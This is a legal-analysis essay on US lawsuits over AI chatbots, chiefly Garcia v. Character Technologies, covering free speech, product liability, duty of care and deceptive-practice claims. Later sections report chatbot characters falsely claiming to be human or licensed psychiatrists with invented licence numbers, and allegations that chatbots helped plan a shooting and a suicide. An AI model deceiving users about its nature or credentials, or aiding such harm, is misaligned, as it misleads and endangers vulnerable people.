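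Legal scholars also disagree about whose speech AI output would be. Peter Salib describes a range of views, including that it is often its creators' speech and that it is better understood as its users'. Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, thinks ordinary First Amendment doctrine would probably protect AI output, and he considers this a reason to rethink the doctrine. Salib warns that if these scholars are right, the consequences for lawmakers could be dire.

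### If the words are speech

A ruling by Judge Conway that the Daenerys character's words were speech might not have ended the case, though the company had argued that it would. *The Listener's First Amendment* separates the question of whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output at all from the question of liability. Garcia's lawyers had also argued that outputs as harmful as these would be unprotected even if they were speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

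Some kinds of speech have little or no protection. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that some states also make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. These categories would not obviously have helped Garcia. Incitement requires intent, which the company almost certainly lacked, and the company would have said that the character was only asking a king to come home.

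Setzer's age might have helped Garcia more. Bergman called it "repugnant" to suggest that a minor has a constitutional right to be sexually groomed by a machine. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court distinguished violence from sexual material, which states have more freedom to keep from children. Garcia could have applied that distinction to the sexual conversations, but she would still have had to connect them to her son's death.

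Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worries about leaving such decisions to juries. He told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that a jury should not be able to call the portrayal unreasonable. He thinks writers should not have to worry about harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience. He also argued that emotional manipulation is no reason to treat chatbots differently, because most great literature is meant to manipulate readers' emotions.

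This is a good argument for protecting a character that anyone can talk to, including one who is in love and longs for death. It is a less convincing defence of every reply the character gives, because the jury in Garcia would have considered what the software said to one boy over ten months, not what the public may watch.

In defamation law, fiction can be a defence because a defamatory statement has to be one that people could take as fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for a magazine that had published a crude parody of a well-known preacher, which the jury had found no one could reasonably believe. But the defence depends on how an audience would understand the words, and a company has to show this rather than just declare it in a disclaimer.

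A court would also have to decide which of Garcia's claims were about words. She complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, and Judge Conway addressed such design choices in a separate part of the order. Claims that a company misled customers about its characters raise different First Amendment issues.

Even where the First Amendment does not apply, a family has to prove an ordinary legal case, including a duty of care and a link between the company's conduct and the death. Bambauer, who also teaches negligence law, doubts that there should be such a duty. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes her as calling the death a tragedy that "would not have happened if Character.AI had not existed", which she does not consider a sufficient reason for liability. According to the article, only wealthy companies could afford the safeguards needed to avoid such lawsuits,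 so liability would protect them from competition. This is a real drawback, but safety rules for cars and medicines have it too.

### The attempted appeal and the settlement

Character Technologies asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal immediately to a higher court, and FIRE's brief supported the request. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait before it can appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a judge can allow an immediate appeal on a debatable legal question if the answer controls the case and might speed it up.

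The judge turned down four requests from outsiders to file briefs on whether to allow an immediate appeal, because she thought the briefs would not help her decide, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In mid-July she refused to allow the appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that one of her reasons was that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her. She evidently did not accept that a First Amendment victory would defeat all of Garcia's claims.

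On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The filing described a "mediated settlement in principle", according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to ABC17 News, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) noted.

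Because of the settlement, Judge Conway never returned to the question she had left open, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, never reviewed her ruling. The settlement is not evidence that Character Technologies expected to lose on the First Amendment, since companies settle for many reasons, such as saving money and avoiding publicity.

### The argument since Garcia

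The ruling remained controversial after the settlement. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), the technology think tank TechFreedom urged AI companies to work tirelessly to prevent more deaths, but argued that people can acknowledge the tragedy without giving up First Amendment principles.

A Delaware case has since tested FIRE's argument that if a chatbot's output isn't speech, it can't be defamatory, because defamation requires a false statement of fact. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, continue a lawsuit alleging that Google's Bard chatbot had made false claims about him, including accusations of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later.

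Her decision did not settle the First Amendment question, but it fits FIRE's view better than the view that a chatbot's words express nothing. It also shows why a company might not always welcome FIRE's view. If a chatbot's output can include statements of fact, the company that runs it may be liable for false ones.

The following month, a federal judge in California considered a question close to Barrett's about algorithms that show people what they like, and refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge reasoned that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and isn't free speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but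 not its decision to recommend it.

Families who sue over AI characters may well borrow the mirror comparison, since a character also adapts to what its user seems to want. Calvert's objection to the use of Barrett's concurrence would apply here too, because a character writes new lines rather than arranging other people's posts as a feed does. The comparison may even hurt the families, because if Daenerys only reflected Setzer's wishes, the company could say that the dangerous ideas came from him.

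The newest arguments concern a chatbot that, according to the reported allegations, was not playing a character. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband, Tiru Chabba, died. She claims that ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a separate lawsuit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

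In September OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit over the FSU shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the widow of a man killed in the attack told the court that the First Amendment did not protect the company from liability, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. By early December there was no sign of a ruling on OpenAI's request.

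As in the mushroom case, the company's defence does not depend on fiction. The closest older case may be the *Hit Man* murder manual case, because Joshi's complaint is also about practical help with a crime. But the *Hit Man* publisher had conceded its intent, so a court would have to decide whether practical help is enough to overcome the First Amendment when the company did not intend a crime.

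## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a character app a product?

Garcia also made claims that did not depend on whether the characters' words were speech. She argued that Character.AI was a defective product. In principle, she could sue over the app's design, such as its lack of an age check, without arguing about the fictional Daenerys character, just as someone hurt by a collapsing theatre seat can sue without arguing about the play.

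Character Technologies replied that its app was a service and that product liability does not cover services. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed this argument in the same order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue, without finding that the app was defective.

### What counts as a product

Whether the app is a product matters most for strict liability, which can hold a seller liable even if it was careful. Florida's courts follow an influential summary of the law that gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but doesn't define the term. A later edition defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, and adds that other things, such as electricity, can count if they are sold and used in a similar way. New European Union rules expressly count software as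 a product, but Judge Conway had to rely on older American cases.

She accepted that words and ideas are generally not products, citing the rulings on Dungeons & Dragons, Mortal Kombat and the Kentucky school shooting. In the Kentucky case, the Sixth Circuit distinguished the ideas in films and games from their physical containers, so a cassette that catches fire is a defective product regardless of the film on it.

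Courts have disagreed about whether an app is more like a physical object or a message. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California state court thought Facebook was closer to a service because it connects people, although the court did not consider features such as recommendation algorithms. The same year, a federal judge in California ruled on lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children. She rejected the companies' "all or nothing" argument that their platforms could not be products, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), and assessed the features separately. She dismissed some claims under the First Amendment or Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what others post, and allowed the remaining claims to continue.

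Two Florida cases also helped Garcia. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A state trial court treated the app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not about ideas in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff complained that a dating app did not check ages and showed the nearest users first. In a recommendation to the court, a federal judge treated these as Grindr's own design choices, but the parties ended the case before the court adopted the recommendation.

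The Lyft case is a less helpful comparison than it seems, because a notification that takes a driver's eyes off the road is dangerous regardless of its content. Most of the harm that Garcia alleged came from what her son read and how he interpreted it.

### A product in part

Garcia complained about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

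The judge's ruling concerned the app, and only some of the complaints about it. If a jury had blamed Setzer's death entirely on a tragic love story, Garcia should have lost her strict liability claims. Commentators have sometimes read the ruling too broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, for example, describes the judge as having treated the company's language model as a product rather than a service.

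The judge's explanation was less careful than her holding. She reasoned that even if conversations with characters had harmed Setzer, those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That test is too easy to pass, because a good lawyer can recast almost any complaint about harmful content as one about a design choice that let the content reach someone. Noah Wilson's mother, for example, could have argued that Yancy would never have played Mortal Kombat if Midway had checked his age, but the Connecticut judge treated her case as one about images and ideas.

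A stricter test is whether an inspector could find the defect without reading anything the characters wrote.

| Alleged defect | Could an inspector find it without reading replies? | What Garcia would have had to show |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | A check would have kept Setzer out or given him a safer version |
| No reporting tool | Yes | Someone would have used it, and the company would have acted |
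| No way to exclude indecent content | Yes, but a filter would have to judge the replies | Setzer or his parents would have turned it on |
| Dots that imitate typing | Yes | They helped make the character seem like a person |
| Stutters and sounds such as "Uhm" | No | They helped make the character seem like a person |
| Characters insisting that they are real | No | Setzer believed them, and this contributed to his death |

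The first two defects can easily be separated from the story, but they are hard to connect to the death. The app was rated for ages 12 and over and Setzer was 14, so an age check that only enforced the rating would have let him in. He also had little reason to report a character he thought he was in love with.

Product liability may cover only part of a reporting system. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed parents' product liability claims against YouTube and TikTok. According to Dechert, a law firm, she ruled that the parents had not clearly identified a product or defect, and that product liability did not cover the platforms' processes for moderating content. A missing report button may be a design defect, but how the company handles a report looks more like moderation.

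The human mannerisms and the insistence on being real, by contrast, could help explain why Setzer took a character so seriously, but they are part of what the character said.

### Is the line illusory?

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, calls the line between an app's defects and the ideas in it "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He also considers an app's design part of its developer's expression, with the same First Amendment protection as the rest. He argues that the government can't require online age checks, so the lack of them can't be a defect.

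The Supreme Court weakened his argument about age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The ruling means that the First Amendment doesn't rule out every such requirement, though it doesn't establish that a jury can demand age checks from an app that mostly offers conversation.

The argument that design is expression goes too far if it covers every feature. An architect may express a great deal in the design of a theatre, but the law still requires fire exits. Goldman could reply that a fire exit doesn't change the play, whereas removing a character's mannerisms changes the character. He faults Judge Conway for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois decision about the game platform Roblox. The court there thought "addictive" was just another way of saying that the game's interactive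 features drew players in.

The best reply to Goldman comes from a social media trial. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She also thought that *Moody*, the Supreme Court's case on moderating posts, had not decided whether the First Amendment prevents liability for harm from design.

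This verdict shows that a court can ask a jury to separate design from content, and that a jury can hold a company liable on that basis. But the verdict was for negligence, so it does not establish that Instagram is a product, and Meta expects to win on appeal. Design is also easier to separate from content on Instagram, because other people write the posts and an endless feed is the same feature whether it shows cats or diets. A stutter in a character's reply is harder to separate from the content because it is part of the text.

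If a character's output is speech, Goldman seems right about its style, because a court that made a novelist remove a stammer from a character's dialogue would clearly be interfering with the novel. A lawyer could argue that mannerisms such as Daenerys's "Uhm" are still design, since they don't depend on the subject and a ban on them would suppress no idea, but the same could be said of the stammer. The typing dots are different because they aren't dialogue and falsely suggest that a person is typing.

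When a character insists that it is real, that is plainly content. A ghost in a story can say "I am real" without misleading anyone. But if a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, the answer describes what the company is providing. Consumer-protection law therefore seems a more natural basis for this complaint than product liability. Judge Conway also let Garcia pursue a deceptive-practice claim.

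### The duty of care and the missing warning

Garcia's negligence claim required a duty of care. Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, except on those who take custody and control of a person, as a hospital does when it confines a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app was enough. Judge Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this.

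Judge Conway found a duty under a more general rule from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about a worker whose trenching machine hit an underground cable. The rule requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others to take precautions, and a later case limits this duty to those in a position to control the risk. She concluded that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public, and pointed to many allegations that they already knew of its dangers.

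The publisher of Dungeons & Dragons had won partly because it had no warning that a player might die. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text, because readers assume that someone means it and will take responsibility for it. The fiction defence assumes that users won't make this mistake, but if the allegation is true, engineers who had worked on the technology expected that some would.

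Garcia also claimed that the company had failed to warn of the app's dangers. The defence objected that she had not shown she monitored her son's use of technology or normally read warnings. In Florida, people can't blame their injuries on what a product's label left out if they never read the label or already knew the danger. But the judge knew of no rule that required Garcia to describe a history of following warnings. It was enough to allege that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks.

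Goldman asks who should have received the warning, since Setzer was the one using the app. The problem is practical as well as legal, because a parent may read the label on a medicine bottle but may never see a notice on a teenager's phone.

Even if Garcia had seen a fiction disclaimer, it might not have been an adequate warning. A notice that a character's words are made up does not warn parents about dependence, sexual conversations or how the app responds to talk of suicide. Such notices work better against the danger that people will believe false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT partly because its disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

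### What Garcia would have had to prove

At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that the design was defective. Some states make plaintiffs prove that a safer design was available. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require this in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Plaintiffs there can instead show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died after using ChatGPT, makes a similar argument about consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

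A specific safer design would have made Garcia's case clearer, because it isn't obvious what an ordinary consumer expects of a fantasy queen. She could have proposed that a character step out of its role and point to help when a user talks about suicide. As with Dr. Vance, this design wouldn't interrupt the story until the user reveals something that may not be part of it.

It is harder to say whether that would have saved Setzer. His last messages were about coming home, so software that looked only for explicit references to suicide in the latest exchange would have missed them. Software that also considered earlier conversations might have recognised the danger, but it would also have interrupted many romantic conversations that really were about going home. A jury could reasonably consider those interruptions a minor drawback. Garcia would still have needed experts to show that such a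 system was feasible in early 2024 and would probably have worked.

Garcia would also have had to show that the defect, and not just the story, contributed to the death. The company could have pointed to the therapist's diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder, and she could have replied that her son's problems followed his use of the app. OpenAI has used this kind of defence in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said Raine's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that he had described risk factors going back years before he used it.

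Finally, the company could have argued, as in *Watters*, that suicide is an independent act that breaks the causal chain. Judge Conway's ruling on duty would not have decided causation, because duty in Florida depends on whether a general kind of harm is foreseeable, while causation depends on whether the particular injury was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. The company could have argued that it had not foreseen Setzer's death, and Garcia could have answered that Setzer had discussed suicide with its characters.

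### When users create the characters

When someone chats with a character on Character.AI, another user may have written that character's name and description. The company might therefore try to rely on Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. For example, if a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

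Bloomberg Government notes that Judge Conway did not address Section 230. The law defines a content provider to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company that helps write content can lose the law's protection for it.

Section 230 may therefore protect the company for some parts of a chat and not others. If the app shows a greeting exactly as a creator typed it, the greeting is the creator's content, and Section 230 probably protects the company. The same goes for a profile in which a user falsely describes a character as a licensed therapist. A reply is different because the model composes it. Garcia alleged that user-made characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Most creators in Lee and Joseph's sample wrote little, which is consistent with that allegation. The question would be harder if a creator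 had written pages of sample dialogue and the character had repeated a line from it word for word.

A company could also argue that other people wrote the text its model was trained on. Boies Schiller Flexner thinks this argument would be hard to sustain when the model writes something new instead of reproducing a particular source. The firm notes that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230. That year, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that the law might not cover AI output, though neither remark binds a court.

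Judges already disagree about software that only selects other people's posts. Quinn Emanuel contrast two rulings. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court said that a personalised feed might sometimes be the platform's own product. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court treated recommendations as protected editorial work. Even the reasoning in *Patterson* would not clearly protect a chatbot, because other people, not the platform, wrote the posts in that case.

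Section 230 would be an even weaker defense against complaints about an age check. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and that they blamed for a fatal car crash. The parents were complaining about Snap's own design, not a message someone had posted.

### Why Google stayed in the case

Google did not run Character.AI, but Judge Conway let Garcia sue it as the alleged maker of a component. In Florida, a component maker can be liable if its part is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helps integrate the part into a product and the integration makes the product defective.

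Garcia alleged that the model behind the app began at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. The judge said it would not have been enough to allege only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. The alleged defect was that the model built into the app was humanlike.

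Judge Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The claim required that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, which she thought a jury could infer from its internal research. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to let the future founders of Character Technologies release an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. The judge distinguished Google's help from Twitter's in a case about terrorists who had used Twitter like anyone else. Google had allegedly tailored its services to one company.

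A Google spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Goldman worries that anyone who supplies a model could become strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. Developers might then refuse to let outsiders use their models.

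The order doesn't go quite that far, since it relied on an unusually close relationship. But the point about cloud computing is weak, because an electricity company also supplies something the app needs to run. Using Google's safety research as evidence of knowledge gives companies an incentive not to investigate their own models. Goldman adds that the judge couldn't yet consider what either company had done to fix the problems after 2021.

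### Product status in later cases

By early December 2026 no appeals court appeared to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. In coordinated California lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI has called the chatbot a "software based service", and the National Law Review says the outcome could depend on that description. In July 2026 lawyers told the judge that they expected the number of these lawsuits to double to at least 50, MLex reported.

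*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI wanted the court to defer to a state lawsuit over his mother's death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, writing that federal courts often handle product liability questions about new technology. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he also doubted the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. Hagens Berman, the law firm suing OpenAI, accurately lists the ruling as a denied motion to dismiss, but it was about which court should hear the case.

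New plaintiffs continue to describe chatbots as products. In a January 2026 complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General calls Character.AI a product and alleges that the company marketed it as harmless "interactive entertainment". In November a North Carolina couple's product liability suit against Google reached a federal court in California. The couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

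Another design-defect suit over Gemini, *Gavalas v. Google*, went to Virginia DeMarchi, the magistrate judge who had dismissed the parents' claims in *Bogard*, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Google can cite her reasoning about moderation, but the disputed words in *Bogard* came from other people rather than from a product like Gemini.

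## Characters that claimed to be real: "Emilie" and "Big sis Billie"

An AI character can claim to be real right after users see a disclaimer that it is fictional. This happened in 2025 to a retired chef in New Jersey, who died. It happened again in 2026 to a state investigator collecting evidence in Pennsylvania.

### Emilie's licence

The Pennsylvania investigator opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". The many results included Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

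He told the character he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". The character claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with Britain's medical regulator. He then asked about Pennsylvania, and Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave a licence number that was not valid for practising medicine in the state.

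These are the state's allegations. Much of the conversation could be read as role-play, since the profile casts the user as a patient and the investigator was presumably acting too. The count of interactions doesn't show how many people used the character or whether any of them believed it. But the question about Pennsylvania is harder to treat as part of a story. By Searle's test, the answer was a mistake, because anyone can compare a licence number with the state's records. A scriptwriter might also invent a licence number for a television doctor, but viewers can't ask that doctor whether she is licensed to treat them.

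Other companies' characters make the same claim. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter for Spotlight PA, a news organisation, gave chatbots hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. On some services the reporter had to create the doctor by writing a description, and a user who has done that is unlikely to believe the doctor's credentials. The test therefore shows that the behaviour is common, but not that it misleads many people.

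### A law that needs no patient

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids practising medicine, or attempting to offer to practise it, without a licence. It also lets the state medical board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured.

The state avoids the hardest part of Garcia's case because it doesn't have to prove that Emilie's advice hurt a patient, or even that the investigator believed it. Licensing laws work this way because patients often can't tell a competent doctor from a fraud until it is too late. The remedy is correspondingly limited. The state wants the court to order the company to stop, starting with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania).

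The state still has some legal problems. The Act applies to a "person", which a language model is not, so the state accuses the company of practising medicine by allowing a character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor. The company could compare itself to a theatre, which doesn't practise medicine by staging a play about a surgeon, but the surgeon in a play doesn't ask audience members about their symptoms and offer them an assessment.

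The company might also invoke Section 230, which may cover the creator's description of Emilie but probably not the licence number, unless the creator supplied it.

The First Amendment is another possible defence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a false claim to an honour or qualification can be protected speech. But the lead opinion distinguished such lies from those told to gain money or another advantage, and from impersonating officials. Claiming a medical licence while offering to assess a patient seems closer to those examples than to a boast about a medal.

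By early December there had been no reported ruling on the injunction. The company's bankruptcy in October has since complicated the case.

### The company's answer

Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that characters made by users "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The spokesperson added that "prominent disclaimers in every chat" remind users that a character is not a real person and that they shouldn't rely on characters for professional advice.

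According to Dechert, the company argues in part that users who know an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. This is a serious argument in a lawsuit where reliance matters. A user who sued over bad advice from Emilie would have to explain why she followed it despite the notice. Disclaimers helped defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* for a similar reason.

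The disclaimer is a weaker defence against a licensing board. The Medical Practice Act doesn't require that a patient relied on the unlicensed doctor, so proof that nobody did would not necessarily end the case. The disclaimer could help the company argue that Emilie never offered to practise medicine, just as an actor wearing a white coat isn't offering treatment. But the licence number makes that argument harder, because its only obvious use is to reassure someone that the treatment is legitimate.

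In May 2026 the New York Senate passed a bill that would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability for matters the bill covers just by telling users they are talking to a machine. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. Dechert reported in June that the bill was waiting for action in the state Assembly.

### The overall impression

Consumer-protection law has long dealt with companies that make a claim in one place and withdraw it in another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a company's conduct is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a message can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is accurate. The company doesn't need to have intended to deceive anyone.

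In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a mailing was deceptive even though its small print was accurate. The defendants had sent people small cheques, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. The small print explained that anyone who cashed the cheque was signing up for internet access, billed monthly. Fewer than 1% of the people billed had ever used the service, which helped the FTC's case.

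Character.AI's notice is easier to defend than that small print because it appears in the chat itself. It also fits what most users come for. Someone who starts a chat with a vampire probably doesn't need the warning, and the vampire's claim to be four hundred years old doesn't make the warning less effective.

But the notice is general, while Emilie's claim to be licensed was specific and answered a direct question. A user who has seen the notice and then asks "Are you really licensed here?" may be trying to find out whether it applies to this character. If Emilie says yes and gives a licence number, the notice has failed when the user most needed it. The company could argue that a reasonable user would believe its own notice over a character's reply. To help settle this, researchers could show people the whole conversation, including the notice, and ask whether Emilie is a real doctor.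 The company would have a problem if one in five said yes, but a fairly good defence if almost nobody did.

Consumer law protects people from mistakes about what they are getting, not from influence in general. A disclaimer could therefore satisfy consumer law even if the character still influenced people, as Green and Brock's experiments suggest it could. A character that misled users about whether it was human could be deceptive even if it never changed their minds about anything else.

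### Deception in Garcia

Megan Garcia sued under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Unlike the Pennsylvania medical board, she had to allege that the deception had affected someone. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida said the claim required a deceptive or unfair practice, actual damages, and a causal link between them. Because such a claim resembles fraud, she also had to specify the statements and how they had misled her son.

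Judge Conway found Garcia's allegations specific enough. Garcia alleged that the company had developed and promoted characters that "insist that they are real people" when users ask, and deny being chatbots. She also pointed to characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", among others, whose descriptions claimed expertise in particular treatments. The judge accepted both as examples of deceptive conduct.

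The defendants objected that the complaint did not show that the deception had harmed Sewell Setzer. Judge Conway treated the two examples differently because Garcia had alleged that her son believed the characters were real, since he lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not, but had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed. Conway concluded that the company's humanlike design had harmed him, at least on the facts alleged, and let the claim continue.

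A character's false claim to be human can support a deception case in Florida, but Garcia's case never reached a jury, and deception would have been hard to prove. Setzer wrote to a fantasy queen under invented names, so he must have known that some of it was made up. The company could have argued that he knew Daenerys was software and loved her anyway, much as Ayrin loved Leo. If a jury had agreed, the deception claim should have failed, even if the attachment had done him great harm. Garcia could have replied that Setzer might have known the dragons were invented and still believed that someone on the other side of the screen missed him.

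This part of the judge's order doesn't discuss Character.AI's disclaimer, so it doesn't decide whether a character's denial outweighs one. At trial the company could have used the disclaimer as evidence of what Setzer knew. A disclaimer in the terms of service might have been less useful, because a company will find it hard to hold a family to a contract they can cancel. Garcia had cancelled any contract her son made with the company, as the law generally allows for minors, and the judge let her seek the value of his subscription fees and data.

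### An invitation to New York

Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in August 2025 on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef. A stroke years earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with Big sis Billie, a flirtatious Meta character based on an earlier one that the company had made with the model Kendall Jenner.

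The character repeatedly told Wongbandue that it was a real woman. It invited him to an apartment in New York and gave him an address. One evening in March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train, though his wife tried to stop him. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, New Jersey, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Horwitz found that the character's first few texts had pushed it off the screen. The notice also left out the most important fact for Wongbandue, that nobody was waiting for him in New York. Most adults would infer that from the word "AI", but Wongbandue, who had trouble finding his way home, might not have, especially after the character had assured him that it was real.

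Consumer law might not have helped him much. When a company aims a product at a vulnerable group, such as children or the very ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Meta did not aim Big sis Billie at people recovering from strokes, so it could ask a court to consider how ordinary adults would understand the character instead, and few of them would set out to meet her. Pennsylvania's approach wouldn't apply either, because the character didn't claim to belong to a licensed profession.

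A negligence case would depend on what Meta could have foreseen. Falling on the way to a train station is an ordinary accident, and Meta could argue that no company can anticipate every journey its users make. *Weirum*, the radio contest case, suggests an answer, because Meta's character, like the radio station, gave someone a reason to hurry. A company with a very large number of users can expect some of them to be confused or desperately lonely, and such a person may accept an invitation that includes an address.

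The fiction defence is also weak here because the story would have worked without the lie. A mystery's plot may depend on a robot passing as human, but Big sis Billie was a friendly character for casual conversation. Meta could have made it admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asked, without spoiling what most users had come for. Wongbandue's daughter told Reuters that she could understand a company wanting to hold someone's attention, but not a chatbot telling her father to visit.

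A truthful answer might not have saved him, since he might have forgotten it or gone anyway. But it would at least have given his wife something to point to when she was trying to keep him at home.

### Kentucky and the word "entertainment"

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, the day after the company told the court in Florida that it was settling with Garcia. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state over harm from a chatbot. Kentucky wants the court to make the company change its practices and pay money (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*).

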